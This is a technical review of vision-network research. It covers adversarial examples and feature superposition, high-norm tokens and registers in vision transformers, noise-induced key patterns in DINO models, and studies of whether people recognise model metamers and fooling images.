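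In their artificial task, the network receives several numbers as evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network compresses the inputs into m dimensions and reads out k classes. The researchers could recalculate the correct answer after any change to the input, which let them count an attack as successful only when it changed the network's answer but not the correct one. With photographs, people have to judge whether the correct answer has changed.

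To turn class j into class k most efficiently, the attacker should change the input by

δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input and the w's are the directions of the two classes. Suppose that there are three classes in two dimensions, that the compressed evidence for each class points in the direction of that class, and that the first two directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the third is (0.71, 0.71), its product with (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1) is zero, and an attack from the first class to the second leaves the evidence for the third alone. If the third is (0.71, −0.71), the product is −1.42, and the attack lowers the evidence for the third class even more than that for the first. Somebody looking at the input would find this change arbitrary, but it follows from the geometry.

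The attacks the computer found had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the formula for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and random directions scored 0. This agreement is weak evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability. In a linear network, the formula is just the gradient of the difference between two logits, so an attack that follows the gradient should find it whatever makes the network vulnerable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also notes that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the cause.

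The experiments that varied the overlap are better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it gave each class its own direction, and 1,000 attempts at an attack all failed. As the number of classes per dimension rose, the share of examples that the network still classified correctly under attack fell steeply:

| Size of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
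|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The same set-up suggests why attacks transfer between networks. With independent inputs, networks that started from different random weights arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the researchers made certain pairs of inputs occur together, 33% transferred. When they correlated all the inputs in a fixed cycle, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. The rule for the correct class was the same throughout, so correlations in the data can give networks shared weaknesses by giving their features the same layout.

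Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer before the output. They measured how far each attack pushed the image towards every class other than the original and the target, and correlated this with the shift predicted from the overlaps between class directions. One attack that changed the classification from truck to car also raised the evidence for ship and lowered it for horse. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the average correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

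With ten dimensions for ten classes, Stevinson and colleagues still found successful attacks, but overlap between the class directions explained very little about them. The transformer was also much less accurate with two dimensions, at 58.7% compared with 89.3%. Similar correlations appeared without a narrow layer when a strong penalty on large weights confined the activations to a few dimensions. They claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and accept that networks can be vulnerable without it. Features in earlier layers may interfere more, but the main experiments did not measure them.

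### Telling interference from fragile evidence

Ilyas and colleagues hold that a pattern's fragility comes from its properties in photographs, whereas on the superposition view it depends on how the network stores the pattern. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and brittle in one that does not. If two networks use the same features but one has more room to store them, they should therefore be equally easy to fool on the first view, but the one with more room should be harder to fool on the superposition view.

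The views also differ on what another network should learn from an attack. Gorton and Lewis suggest that interference could explain why networks learn from mislabelled photographs, since the attacks contain combinations of useful features. But if an attack makes a network classify an image as a cat by adding faint traces of windows and wheels, a new network should learn that windows and wheels mean "cat", which would not help it recognise real cats. The explanation works only if the traces are also related to cats, or if the new network's features overlap in the same way as the old one's. Real but faint evidence explains the result more directly. Interference peculiar to one network better explains Nakkiran's attacks, which hardly transferred to other networks.

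Both mechanisms could operate together, because fragile features take up space in the network. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the toy model of 100 features in 20 dimensions, but with 30 strong features to represent robust ones and 70 faint features to represent non-robust ones. After adversarial training, the model dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels of sparsity, whereas after ordinary training it kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. On this account, adversarial training removes fragile features, which reduces superposition because fewer features remain to be stored.

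However, the set-up nearly guarantees this result. The faint features never exceeded 0.2, while the attacks could make changes with a norm of roughly 1 or more, enough to mask any of them. The toy model also only reconstructs its input, so its faint features do not predict a class, which non-robust features must do by definition. Elimadi acknowledges that the set-up is only an approximation and that the idea still needs testing on real networks.

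Researchers could test Elimadi's account now by measuring superposition in the fairly robust networks trained on Ilyas and colleagues' images, which lack most non-robust features, and in identical networks trained on the original photographs. Lower superposition in the robust networks would support the account. If it were the same in both, superposition alone could not explain why the ordinary networks were vulnerable. The comparison would need several measures, since reconstruction error and the effective number of features may not agree.

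The reverse experiment would distinguish the two views more clearly, but it requires a way to reduce the overlaps throughout a real network while the network keeps using the same features. If attacks then needed much larger changes to succeed, interference would be the main cause. If small changes still worked, the weakness would come from the faint patterns, and training a new network on the relabelled attacks would show how much real evidence those patterns contain.

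## Strange activations in vision transformers

Vision transformers produce some odd activations without any search, unlike optimised static, which appears only after someone has searched for it. On ordinary photographs, a few patch tokens, the vectors that represent small squares of the image, grow many times longer than the others. The tokens also form smooth patterns across images of pure noise, which contain nothing to detect. Both may be exceptions to feature visualisation's assumption that a strong activation means the network has detected something in the image.

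### Very long tokens on plain background

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found the long tokens while trying to explain why a newer model did worse than an older one at finding objects. LOST, a program that finds objects without labels by comparing patches, worked well with DINO, the self-supervised transformer from 2021, but badly with DINOv2, although DINOv2 did very well on tasks such as estimating depth.

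The researchers measured the norm, or length, of each patch token at the output of the largest DINOv2 model. Most norms were between 0 and 100, but a separate group, 2.37% of the tokens, had norms above 150. These high-norm tokens first stood out around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Of the six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them. They also appeared in DeiT-III, which learns from labels, and OpenCLIP, which learns from captions, but not in the original DINO.

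High-norm tokens form mostly on plain background. Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours before the first attention layer and found that the patches that later became high-norm tokens were very similar to their neighbours. These patches were also more common near the edges of the image, where photographs tend to show background.

To find out what these tokens contain, the team trained linear probes, simple models that predict one property from a single token. The table compares high-norm tokens with ordinary ones and the class token, which collects information from the whole image.

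| What the probe predicts | Ordinary token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Model of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

A patch of empty sky doesn't show what type of aircraft is in the picture, so that information must have come from elsewhere in the image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. This discards what each reused token held about its own patch.

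### Registers

If the network uses patches because it needs scratch space, it should stop once it has space elsewhere. Darcet and colleagues therefore added registers, a few extra tokens that have learned starting values and do not correspond to any part of the image. The registers take part in attention like other tokens, and the network discards them at the output.

The team trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III with and without registers. Adding registers removed the high-norm patch tokens from all three, and in DINOv2 the registers had high norms instead. A probe could identify the type of aircraft in an image from a model's single register with 71.1% accuracy, compared with 73.3% from the high-norm tokens of a model without registers. One register was enough to remove the visible spots from attention maps. The team normally used four, which increased computation by less than 2%.

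Adding registers to DINOv2 raised the share of images in which LOST correctly found an object from 35.3% to 55.4% in one standard collection. DeiT-III improved from 11.7% to 27.1%, but OpenCLIP fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. The original DINO still did better, at 61.9%, so high-norm tokens were probably not the only problem.

DINOv3 also has registers. According to *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), the model's developers chose registers after comparing them with two other remedies, which change the attention calculation instead of adding tokens.

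### Which findings hold in other networks

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) repeated these experiments and added more networks. Two of the added networks, Swin and PVT, are hierarchical transformers, which merge patches into a coarser grid in later layers. The letters S, B, L and G after a model's name stand for small, base, large and giant.

| Original claim | Result of the reassessment |
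|---|---|
| Spots in attention maps are high-norm tokens | True of DINOv2-G, but in DINOv2-L some tokens attract a lot of attention without being especially long |
| High-norm tokens appear in large models | True, but smaller models such as OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-S also have them |
| They form on redundant patches | True of DINOv2-G, DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B, only slightly true of Swin-S, and not true of PVT-b2 |
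| They hold little local and much global information | Broadly true of the same three models, but not of the hierarchical ones |
| Registers remove them without harming accuracy | True of DINOv2, the only family tested with registers |

The evidence for the fourth claim is more consistent on global information than on local information. With DINOv2-G, a classifier given a single high-norm token was right 68.3% of the time, compared with 50.0% for an ordinary token. High-norm tokens also led by about ten points with DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B. In the test of local information with OpenCLIP-B, predictions of a token's position were exactly right slightly more often for high-norm tokens than for ordinary ones (8.2% against 6.8%), but the wrong predictions for high-norm tokens were further off.

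In PVT-b2, a token's position could be identified 100% of the time for high-norm tokens and only 37.8% of the time for ordinary ones. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute this to a design that preserves spatial information, but there may be a simpler reason. If the network ends with a 7 by 7 grid of tokens, as PVT typically does, the 2% with the highest norms amount to about one token per image. A perfect score would be easy if that token were always in the same place.

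The reassessment also found that giving classifiers the registers as well as the class token and the average patch barely changed their accuracy, which went from 82.28% to 82.12% for DINOv2-S and from 86.62% to 86.74% for DINOv2-L. However, *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) reports that registers contain useful information that complements the class token. Whether registers help may depend on the task, since the reassessment tested only ImageNet classification.

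### A few neurons decide where they appear

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traces the high norms to particular neurons. In OpenCLIP-B, the norms jump at layer 6, in the small network that processes each token separately. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer have consistently large activations on high-norm tokens. The paper calls these register neurons and reports a similar group of fewer than 25 at layer 17 of DINOv2-L.

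These register neurons determine where the high norms appear. For each one, the researchers took its highest activation anywhere in the image, copied that value to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch then became a high-norm token. They could also arrange several of these tokens in the shape of a heart. Editing randomly chosen neurons did not have this effect, even when the researchers gave them the register neurons' high values.

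The same edit can move the high norms out of the image and into an extra token that starts as a list of zeros. This gives an existing model a register without retraining. With DINOv2-L, the added register raised LOST's success rate from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers. But when the team set the register neurons to zero without moving their activations elsewhere, OpenCLIP-B's ImageNet accuracy dropped by about 20%. The network therefore needs the high norms, but they don't have to be on any particular patch.

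Jiang and colleagues also used the edit to defend CLIP against misleading words written on photographs. They moved the high norms onto the patches that contained the writing, and the attacks' success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Covering the text with a plain colour reduced it to 7.6%. Compared with the probes, the edit is better evidence that high-norm tokens lose their local information, because the researchers chose which patches to change and the words on them stopped affecting CLIP's answer.

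Register neurons are a problem for anyone who wants to name every neuron after something it detects. Jiang and colleagues point out that the role of these neurons doesn't depend on the image's content, so nobody could discover it by relating their activations to image features. The patches that activate such a neuron most would nearly all show plain background, so a researcher might well call it a sky or wall detector. An optimised image could encourage the same mistake if a plain area raises the activation.

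### Storage or a constant

The scratch-space account says that high-norm tokens hold information about the current image. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), which also examines vision transformers, argues that they mainly supply a constant. In attention, each token receives a mixture

p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where each v is the information that one token offers and the p's are proportions that add up to 1. A token therefore has to take in something even if nothing in the image is useful to it. If one token offers the same v for every image, the others can direct most of their attention there and receive a fixed amount, which works like the bias in an ordinary neuron. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, supports this reading. It reports that the size of these activations is fairly stable across images, and that high-norm tokens don't form if the attention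 calculation allows an output of exactly zero.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* provides the best evidence that the registers act as a constant. It replaced their contents with fixed values, the same for every image, and found that accuracy hardly changed. If the registers had been storing information that the network needed for classification, accuracy should have fallen.

A token can be mostly constant and still contain the information that the probes found. Suppose one entry of a token is always 150, while 1,000 others are about 1 in size and vary with the image. The norm is √(150² + 1,000) ≈ 153, so nearly all of the length comes from the constant, but the other entries could still identify an aircraft. A probe shows only that the information is there, not that the network uses it. The experiment with fixed registers is therefore more relevant to what the tokens are for,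 although it tested only some tasks. Jiang and colleagues also found that one artificial register, built from the largest values in four trained ones, reproduced much of their combined effect on the other tokens, with a cosine similarity of 0.83. Because the similarity is below 1, registers may do more than hold large values.

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) offer a different explanation for why background patches contain global information. Training usually rewards a correct answer for the whole image, and attention lets any patch take in information from any other, so the network can use irrelevant background patches as a shortcut for representing the whole image. They call this lazy aggregation. Their remedy, controlling which patches contribute to the class token, improved results on 12 benchmarks. Their account is compatible with the scratch-space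 explanation, but they attribute the behaviour to the training signal rather than a shortage of room.

### Whether high-norm tokens carry texture

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, propose that high-norm tokens carry background texture. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the highest-norm patch tokens of DINOv2-S and another on the register tokens of a version with registers. They then used Gemma 3 to describe the nine patches that activated each feature most. It tended to describe high-level concepts for the register features, and mostly backgrounds and textures for the high-norm token features.

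These descriptions are weak evidence about what the tokens contain, because if high-norm tokens form on plain background, the patches beneath them will show plain background whatever information the tokens hold. To check, the team also mapped the activations into CLIP's space, where the features grouped in much the same way. But texture alone can't explain how Darcet and colleagues' probes identified types of aircraft. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) assumes the opposite and uses sparse autoencoders to look for features that carry global information in CLIP's high-norm tokens.

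Varma and colleagues then removed five features at a time and measured how much less the network's representation of the image resembled the original.

| Source of the features | Drop after removing the five most active | Drop after removing the five least active |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| Longest patch tokens | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65% | 0.30% |
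| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

Varma and colleagues describe the register features as roughly 150 times more important than the others. But removing the least active register features did almost as much damage as removing the most active ones, so the damage can have little to do with what the features mean. They accept this and suggest that the registers fail as a group once the disturbance is large enough. Replacing one register with its average value lowered the similarity by only about 0.01, but when they replaced a second one as well, the drop was about 0.50.

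The autoencoder may also be responsible for some of the 48%. To remove a feature, the program replaces the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. For the autoencoders trained only on registers or long tokens, the reconstructions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the originals, so the replacement changes the registers a lot even before any feature is removed. A run that used the reconstruction with every feature kept would show how much of the 48% comes from the replacement.

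It is also doubtful that these long patch tokens are the same phenomenon. Varma and colleagues took the longest 2.37% of tokens at layer 8 of DINOv2-S, the share that Darcet and colleagues had measured in the giant model. Taking a fixed percentage selects tokens in any model, whether or not they form a separate group, and Darcet and colleagues found no such group in the smaller versions of DINOv2. In the reassessment, the longest tokens of DINOv2-S did not fall on redundant patches, and they were barely better than ordinary tokens for classification (57.0% against 55.6%).

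The removal had only a tiny effect, which is another reason for doubt. The long tokens in DINOv2-S hardly seem to matter, whereas OpenCLIP-B lost about 20% of its accuracy without its register neurons, though the comparison is rough because the interventions differ. Something similar could still exist inside the small model, because Baxevanakis and colleagues found unusually long vectors in its attention calculation, most of which no longer stood out in the final output. A plot of the norms at layer 8 would show whether a separate group exists there. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover one layer of a small model. They have trained autoencoders for DINOv2-L, where high-norm tokens certainly exist, but have not yet repeated the analysis on it.

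### Patterns on white noise

The second oddity involves all the tokens, not just a few. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) borrows a test from research on human perception, in which people look at pure noise and report what they see. In the paper's noise images, every colour value of every pixel is an independent random number, so nothing in the image connects neighbouring patches. If those patches still get similar vectors, the similarity must come from the network.

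The test works as follows.

1. The researchers feed the network a noise image of 448 by 448 pixels. In the last layer, they record each patch's key, which is the vector that other tokens compare themselves with in attention.
2. They subtract the average key and find the directions along which the keys vary most.
3. For each direction, they write each patch's value in its place on the grid, which gives a map.
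4. They check whether neighbouring patches on the map have similar values.

The last step uses a statistic called Moran's I:

I = (average of cₐc_b over all neighbouring pairs) / (average of cₐ² over all patches)

where cₐ and c_b are the values of two patches that share an edge. Take a grid of 28 by 28 patches. If the left half has the value 1 and the right half −1, nearly every pair of neighbours agrees and I is about 0.96. A chessboard of 1 and −1 gives −1, and random values give about 0. Lin and colleagues call a direction coherent if I is at least 3/√N above the value expected by chance, where N is the number of patches. On this grid, I must therefore be at least about 0.11. They start with the direction that varies most and keep going until one fails. The directions they keep make up what they call the pareidolic subspace.

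DINO-B produced only a weak gradient from top to bottom. DINOv2-B produced patterns aligned with the grid, and DINOv3-B produced smooth waves across the whole image, with I between 0.96 and 1.00 for the leading directions.

To find out how much of the response is the same for every noise image, the team used eight of them and calculated

κ = ⟨A, B⟩ / E

Here A is the average response to the first four images, B is the average response to the other four, and ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. E is the average sum of squares of a single response. Suppose each response consists of a fixed pattern with a sum of squares of 3 and an image-specific part with a sum of squares of 1. The image-specific parts are unrelated, so their products roughly cancel, and κ is about 3/4. In the last layer, κ was 0.20 to 0.24 for DINO, 0.65 to 0.78 for DINOv2 and 0.95 to 0.96 for DINOv3.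 DINOv3's last-layer keys on a noise image therefore barely depend on the noise.

### What the pattern does to photographs

The same directions dominate the keys for real photographs. In DINOv2-B, the subspace contains 8% of the directions but 53% of the variance. In DINOv3-B, it contains 2% of the directions but 65% of the variance. The subspace accounts for the same shares of the squared distances between patches, so most of the difference a program measures between two patches lies along these few directions.

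This matters for methods that find objects by grouping similar patches, such as TokenCut, which divides an image's patches into two groups using the cosine similarity between their keys. With DINOv2 and DINOv3, TokenCut often drew a box that ran along two edges of the picture and covered at least 40% of its area. Such boxes missed the object in 34% to 58% of photographs, depending on the model. With DINOv3-B, it drew the same kind of box on all 50 noise images.

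Lin and colleagues corrected this by shrinking each direction in the subspace until it varies no more on noise than a typical direction outside the subspace. For example, a direction with 100 times the typical variance is multiplied by 0.1. The correction needs one noise image and no training. The table gives the percentage of photographs in one collection in which TokenCut correctly found an object.

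| Model | Unchanged | With trained registers | Subspace scaled down |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 40.7 | 43.3 | 63.4 |
| DINOv2-B | 47.7 | 49.0 | 65.4 |
| DINOv2-L | 46.4 | 58.9 | 65.5 |
| DINOv3-S | 39.6 | built in | 65.4 |
| DINOv3-B | 42.5 | built in | 68.1 |
| DINOv3-L | 39.9 | built in | 63.2 |

The original DINO-B scored 68.7, so the correction closes most of the gap. On a larger collection, DINOv3-B improved even more, from 27.0 to 58.7. Scaling down the same number of random directions did not help, and making the subspace larger reduced the score. Registers helped much less, except in DINOv2-L, where high-norm tokens are known to occur. DINOv3 has registers but still shows the strongest pattern on noise, so this pattern and the high-norm tokens seem to be largely separate.

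The keys contained the information about objects even before the correction. A classifier trained on DINOv3-B reached 77.2% accuracy on ImageNet with or without the correction, because training can adjust how much weight each direction gets. TokenCut has no training and gives every direction its full weight.

The team also added DINOv3-B's noise pattern to the keys of DINO-B. When the pattern made up about as much of the variance as it does in DINOv3-B, DINO-B found objects about as badly as DINOv3-B did. Performance fell just as much when the team shuffled the pattern's values among the patches, which destroyed the waves. The harm therefore comes from the amount of variance in these directions, not the pattern's shape.

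### A loss on individual patches

DINO's training compares only the outputs for whole crops of an image. DINOv2 and DINOv3 add a second task, first used in iBOT, in which the network predicts the features of patches hidden from it. Lin and colleagues suspected this patch-level loss because κ was high in the middle layers of all four models but fell towards the final layers only in DINO.

They measured κ in the last layer of 24 self-supervised models from 11 families. It was between 0.48 and 0.96 in every model trained with a patch-level loss, and between 0.08 and 0.24 in every model trained only on whole images. These models also differ in data and size, so they trained pairs of small transformers that differed only in the loss.

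- Two networks started from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes. The one with the patch-level loss had a strong noise pattern within 10 rounds of training, and the other never caught up with it. At the end it was 5.6 points worse at finding objects, but better at classification (69.7% against 66.3%).
- Two copies of a finished iBOT model trained for another 20,000 steps. The copy that no longer used the patch-level loss soon had a much weaker pattern, and it ended up 8.4 points better at finding objects.

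Together, the results of adding the loss and of removing it are strong evidence that the loss keeps the pattern in the last layer. The pattern appears in the middle layers with or without the loss, so the loss does not create it. Each experiment used only one pair of small networks, so the size of the effect in a model like DINOv3-L is less certain.

### How far the word "pareidolia" fits

Lin and colleagues use the word by analogy with human perception, and say their finding is different in kind from the illusory faces in earlier research on networks. The analogy is accurate in one respect. The input contains no evidence for the pattern, so the pattern must come from the observer.

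The rest of the comparison is weaker. Gradients, grids and waves do not depict anything, and no part of the experiment shows that the network identifies the noise as an object. There is also a more ordinary explanation, based on patch position. Every patch of white noise has the same statistics, so across many images only position consistently distinguishes one patch from another. Any pattern that recurs across noise images must therefore depend on position. A transformer receives information about each patch's position, and κ may largely measure how much of that information remains in the keys.

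One of the team's own controls supports this. They repeated the correction with a plain grey image, in which all patches are identical except for their position. For DINOv2-B, the result was as good as with noise (66.1 against 65.4), but for DINOv3-B it was worse (60.4 against 68.1). Position would also explain the effect of the patch-level loss, since a network can't predict a hidden patch without keeping track of its position.

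Lin and colleagues prefer to explain the loss in terms of expectations. A network that must predict hidden patches learns what patches usually contain, and noise contains nothing to correct these expectations. They also compared their method with one that removes the directions from which a linear model can predict a patch's coordinates. That method reached only 49.6 for DINOv2-B and 56.0 for DINOv3-B, so the pattern is more than a plain record of row and column. But waves can encode position in a way that a linear model would partly miss.

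Both explanations could be right if the network has learned to associate different positions with different content, such as sky at the top and ground at the bottom. Researchers could test this by comparing keys from noise with keys from photographs. If the keys along the top edge of a noise image resembled those of real sky, the network would be filling in likely content, and "pareidolia" would be a much better name for the effect.

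## Whether people respond to images made for machines

If the strange patterns in optimised images are real evidence about objects, other vision systems might respond to them too. Human vision is the obvious one to test, but the experiments seem to contradict one another. In some, people see only noise in an image that a network responds to as it would to a photograph of a dog. In others, people can often guess which label a network gave to a meaningless pattern, or they lean slightly towards a wrong class after an image is altered by two brightness levels.

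The results conflict partly because the experiments measure different things. Someone may guess that a machine labelled an orange-yellow blob a "bagel" without seeing a bagel in it. Someone may also pick "cat" slightly more often because of a change that looks like noise, while having no doubt that the picture shows an omelette.

### Images that match a photograph inside the network

A model metamer is an image optimised to produce the same activations as a given photograph at a chosen layer of a network. The term "metamer" comes from research on colour vision, where it describes physically different lights that look identical because they affect the eye's sensors equally. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used model metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* to find out which differences between images networks are insensitive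 to, and whether people are insensitive to them too.

The researchers started with white noise and followed the gradient to bring its activations at one layer closer to those of the photograph. Every later layer depends only on that layer, so the match carries through to the network's final answer. Activations in earlier layers can still differ. For example, if a layer keeps only the average brightness of two pixels, it gives the same result for 0.5 and 0.5 as for 0.9 and 0.1, and no later layer can tell the pairs apart.

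A network trained to name objects has to ignore some differences, such as the direction of the light. If it ignores only what people also ignore when they name objects, a metamer of a dog photograph should still look like a dog to people, though not necessarily the same dog. Feather and colleagues therefore asked people to recognise the metamers rather than judge whether they looked identical to the photographs. They kept only metamers whose activations matched the original's far more closely than the activations of two random photographs match each other, and that the network put in the same class as the original.

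Participants saw a photograph or a metamer, followed by a noise mask, and picked one of 16 object categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In one group, 22 people saw metamers from five standard ImageNet networks, and in another, 21 people saw metamers from five networks trained on larger collections. For most networks, people could fully recognise metamers from the early layers, which closely resembled the photographs. Their accuracy then fell from layer to layer and ended near 6.25%, although the networks recognised the metamers as well as the photographs. People's answers for the late layers had no reliable pattern, so they did not tend to make the same mistakes.

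Training without labels produced much the same result. Training on pictures that reduce a network's reliance on texture did too, so a preference for texture over shape can't explain the mismatch. Feather and colleagues found the same decline in two networks that recognise speech, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise for all five vision networks in the first comparison, whereas training with random changes of the same size did not. But people still recognised late-layer metamers less well than photographs, and their scores overstate how recognisable the metamers were, because a very distorted image can be enough to choose correctly among 16 categories. A smoothness penalty, which Feather and colleagues otherwise left out, also made metamers from an ordinary network easier to recognise, though it helped less than adversarial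 training did.

A network's resistance to attack does not seem to explain how recognisable its metamers are. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between the two was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally hard to fool, but the one that smoothed its activations before reducing the size of the grid had much more recognisable metamers. Smoothing prevents fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones, so this result supports the view that strides and pooling cause some of the strangeness. However, the improvement was mostly in the middle layers, so the mismatch at the end of the network must have another cause.

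Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The others generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet50. Across all the networks and layers, metamers that were hard for people to recognise were also hard for other networks. The difficulty therefore seems to come mainly from each network ignoring some things that people and other networks do not, rather than from a general difference between people and machines.

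This counts against the idea that the noise consists mostly of evidence shared by all networks. It is harder to reconcile with the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a new network learned to classify photographs from similar images that also started as noise. But the two experiments test different abilities. A new network can learn from a faint pattern that recurs across thousands of images, but the same pattern may be too weak to decide an already trained network's answer for a single image. Ilyas and colleagues also used only ten classes of tiny pictures, which makes the task easier.

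### Matching several networks at once

If each network has its own peculiarities, an image that matches a photograph in several networks should be easier for people to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025). They adjusted an image for ten steps with one network, then ten with the next, for a total of 40,000 steps. They matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

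At 80%, a set of four convolutional networks gave recognisable images, but single networks and a set of four ordinary vision transformers did not. Images from robust transformers looked natural but scored low on recognisability, so an image can look natural without preserving the object.

Matching a second network restricts the image further only if that network responds to something that the first ignores. Suppose one network computes the sum of two pixels and the other their difference. Many pairs of pixels match the original pair in either network alone, but only the original pair matches in both. If both networks computed the sum, the second would add nothing. So even if the improvement comes from these added restrictions, it supports Feather and colleagues' conclusion that networks ignore different things.

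This does not show that people would recognise the images equally well, because Lukas and colleagues scored recognisability with classifiers and appearance with nine automatic measures. Also, the only convolutional network in their main comparison was VGG19, which was not in the set of four, so some of the difference may come from the choice of networks.

### Images that differ inside the network but keep its answer

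In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), Tausani, Muratore and colleagues examined invariance without using a gradient. They began with an image that strongly activates a class unit of ResNet50, such as the one for "cup". They then searched for images that activated the class unit about as strongly but produced activations in an earlier layer as different as possible from those of the first image. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the 4,096 numbers that control an image generator and kept the versions that best met both goals.

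Maximising the difference between the images' pixels mainly changed their brightness and contrast. Maximising the difference in middle layers changed the texture, and doing so in late layers changed the pose. These changes are more familiar than the noise in metamers, but a generator trained on natural images could hardly have produced noise anyway.

The team asked 25 people to classify the images from 12 options, so chance was 8.3%. Images from the robust network were easier to recognise overall than those from the ordinary network, as in the work on metamers. But this advantage shrank as the team moved the required difference to later layers, because the robust network's images became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier. Adversarial training may therefore bring a network closer to people in how it treats pixels, but not in its more abstract features.

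The two studies are hard to compare directly because they treat layers in opposite ways. Feather and colleagues make the images produce matching activations in a layer, while Tausani and colleagues make the activations there differ and preserve only the class unit's activation at the end of the network. They preserve it only approximately, as it fell by 34% on average in the test that varied the pixels.

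In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) changed a photograph along directions taken from a robust ResNet50, asked participants to tell the result from the original, and used their answers to set the size of the next change. Participants were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than in its late ones. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches human vision less well in its early processing, which seems to be the reverse of what the metamers suggest.

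Both results can be true. The early layers may respond to fine differences that people miss, which is the mismatch *MAME* reveals, so two images that match in those layers also look alike to people. The late layers may not respond to differences that people consider important, and metamers reveal this mismatch.

### Guessing the label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants about a machine that looks at pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess those answers. They used Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images, as well as digits, photographs and three-dimensional objects altered to make networks misclassify them. They recruited 400 people for the experiment with three-dimensional objects and 200 for each of the other seven.

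Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often the average participant agreed. The table gives both figures.

| Images and task | Chance | Average agreement | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
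| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| Fooling images, guess the machine's label from 48 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" with the same 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| Images like television static, match one of eight to a label | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| Altered digits, nine options | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
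| Photographs with a small altered patch, two labels | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| Altered three-dimensional objects, two labels | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

The last two columns give very different impressions. With 48 labels, about nine in ten participants beat chance, but the average participant agreed with the machine on only about five of the 48 images. None of the 335 people in those two experiments agreed with it on half of them. In the share who beat chance, a participant who agreed twice counts as much as one who agreed 48 times, and Dujmović and colleagues calculate that blindfolded people choosing at random would score about 45% on that measure. Still, the average agreement was nearly five times what guessing would give, so people have some ability to guess the labels, though it is modest.

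The ability also depends heavily on the image. One fooling image labelled "chain-link fence" looks like a chain-link fence, but agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that for many of the others, people were using a colour or a curve to rule out unlikely labels. They tested this with ten of the images and four labels for each. One image, which the network called a volcano, contained a bright orange curve. Participants chose between "volcano", "missile", "table lamp" and "lighter", all of which could involve such a curve. Agreement was 49.8% with randomly chosen labels but 28.5% with labels chosen this way, where chance was 25%.

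The test was hard because the researchers had hand-picked rival labels that resembled the image. But the network's 1,000 possible labels included these rivals, and it still assigned more than 99% confidence to the label it chose. Participants could not see why it chose "volcano" over "missile".

The result was similar for 20 images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the other labels were random, but less often than chance when the other labels resembled the image. In the second condition, two randomly chosen networks agreed more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time. An image is therefore not necessarily meaningful to people just because networks agree on its label.

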